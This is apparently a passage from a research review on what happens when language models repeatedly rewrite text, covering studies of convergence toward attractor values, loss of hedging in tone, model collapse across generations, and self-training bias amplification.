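Longer chains do not always converge. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase 450 sentences from books, films and news 50 times each. When a model always chose the most probable next token, it usually fell into a short cycle within a few steps. One model alternated between writing that "we begin" and "we start" with a prologue. When GPT-4o-mini sampled its tokens instead, it averaged 24 to 31 different sentences per chain, depending on the type of text. In runs of 500 rewrites, it averaged 104 to 163, and at least two-thirds of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps.

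Whether diversity rises or falls depends partly on the starting text. Random rewriting can only increase the variety of a single sentence, which has an entropy of zero, but a large collection of different sentences can lose variety if many of them are rewritten into the same few phrasings. Geng and colleagues count any difference in wording as a new sentence, so a chain can score as highly diverse even if every sentence in it takes the same position on the tax.

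For the question of extremes, it is more informative to follow a property of the text. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 rewrites from 20 human texts, and measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is close to zero, texts end up at nearly the same value wherever they start. In an invented example with I at 0.10 and s at 0.2, repeated rewriting lowers a text's toxicity from 0.9 to 0.28 and raises another's from 0.1 to 0.12. A text that starts at I/(1 − s), which is 0.125 here, ends at the same value. The researchers call such a point an attractor.

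Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction for toxicity than for length. They also found stronger attraction when the model was told to "take inspiration from" a text than when it was told to rephrase the text without changing the meaning, which left it less freedom. Texts often had significantly different properties after many rewrites than after one, so the result of a single pass, as in *Stance Drift*, can't predict the end of a chain. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) summarises the evidence as convergence toward equilibrium values, but it also cites Tacheny, who distinguishes loops that contract toward an attractor from loops that diverge.

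A text can also come to sound more extreme without taking a new position. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* followed 600 BBC news articles through 12 rounds of translation into another language and back. Hedging words such as "perhaps" became rarer, while words that present a claim as fact or point to evidence became more common. A reader could then mistake a cautious claim for a confident one.

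### When the model changes as well

Repeated rewriting by a frozen model pulls every text toward the same position, but training can move that position. Suppose opinions lie on a scale from −1 to +1, and each rewrite moves a text halfway toward the model's preferred position, 0.2. A text that starts at 0 reaches 0.19 after five rewrites and then stays near 0.2. If training also raises the preferred position by 0.1 after each rewrite, the text reaches 0.50 after five rewrites and continues to rise. Experiments with frozen models can measure only the pull toward the preferred position, not the shift in that position. Comparing the same series of rewrites with and without training between them would separate the two effects.

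Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, came close to such a separation. They trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations on text from the previous generation, but restarted from the original model each time, so only the text could carry changes forward, as in a rewriting chain. They measured how closely similarity in sentence structure corresponded to similarity in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Without a filter, this figure rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose and then fell when the starting text was artificially regular, so the early rise was not just the removal of irregularities. Keeping the 70% of passages that a larger model rated most informative and consistent prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not.

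The theory of iterated learning still predicts some of what happens when changes to the parameters do accumulate. Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on its own answers, which another model ranked for helpfulness. They expected the loop to amplify a preference for length, and the answers did grow longer over training. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while helpfulness stayed high, but demanding too much brevity made the answers less helpful.

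Protecting the quality of the text may not stop such a preference from growing. In *Bias Amplification* (2025), Wang found that GPT-2's growing rightward political lean persisted even when countermeasures reduced model collapse. Different sets of neurons were associated with the lean and with the collapse, which suggests the two have separate causes.
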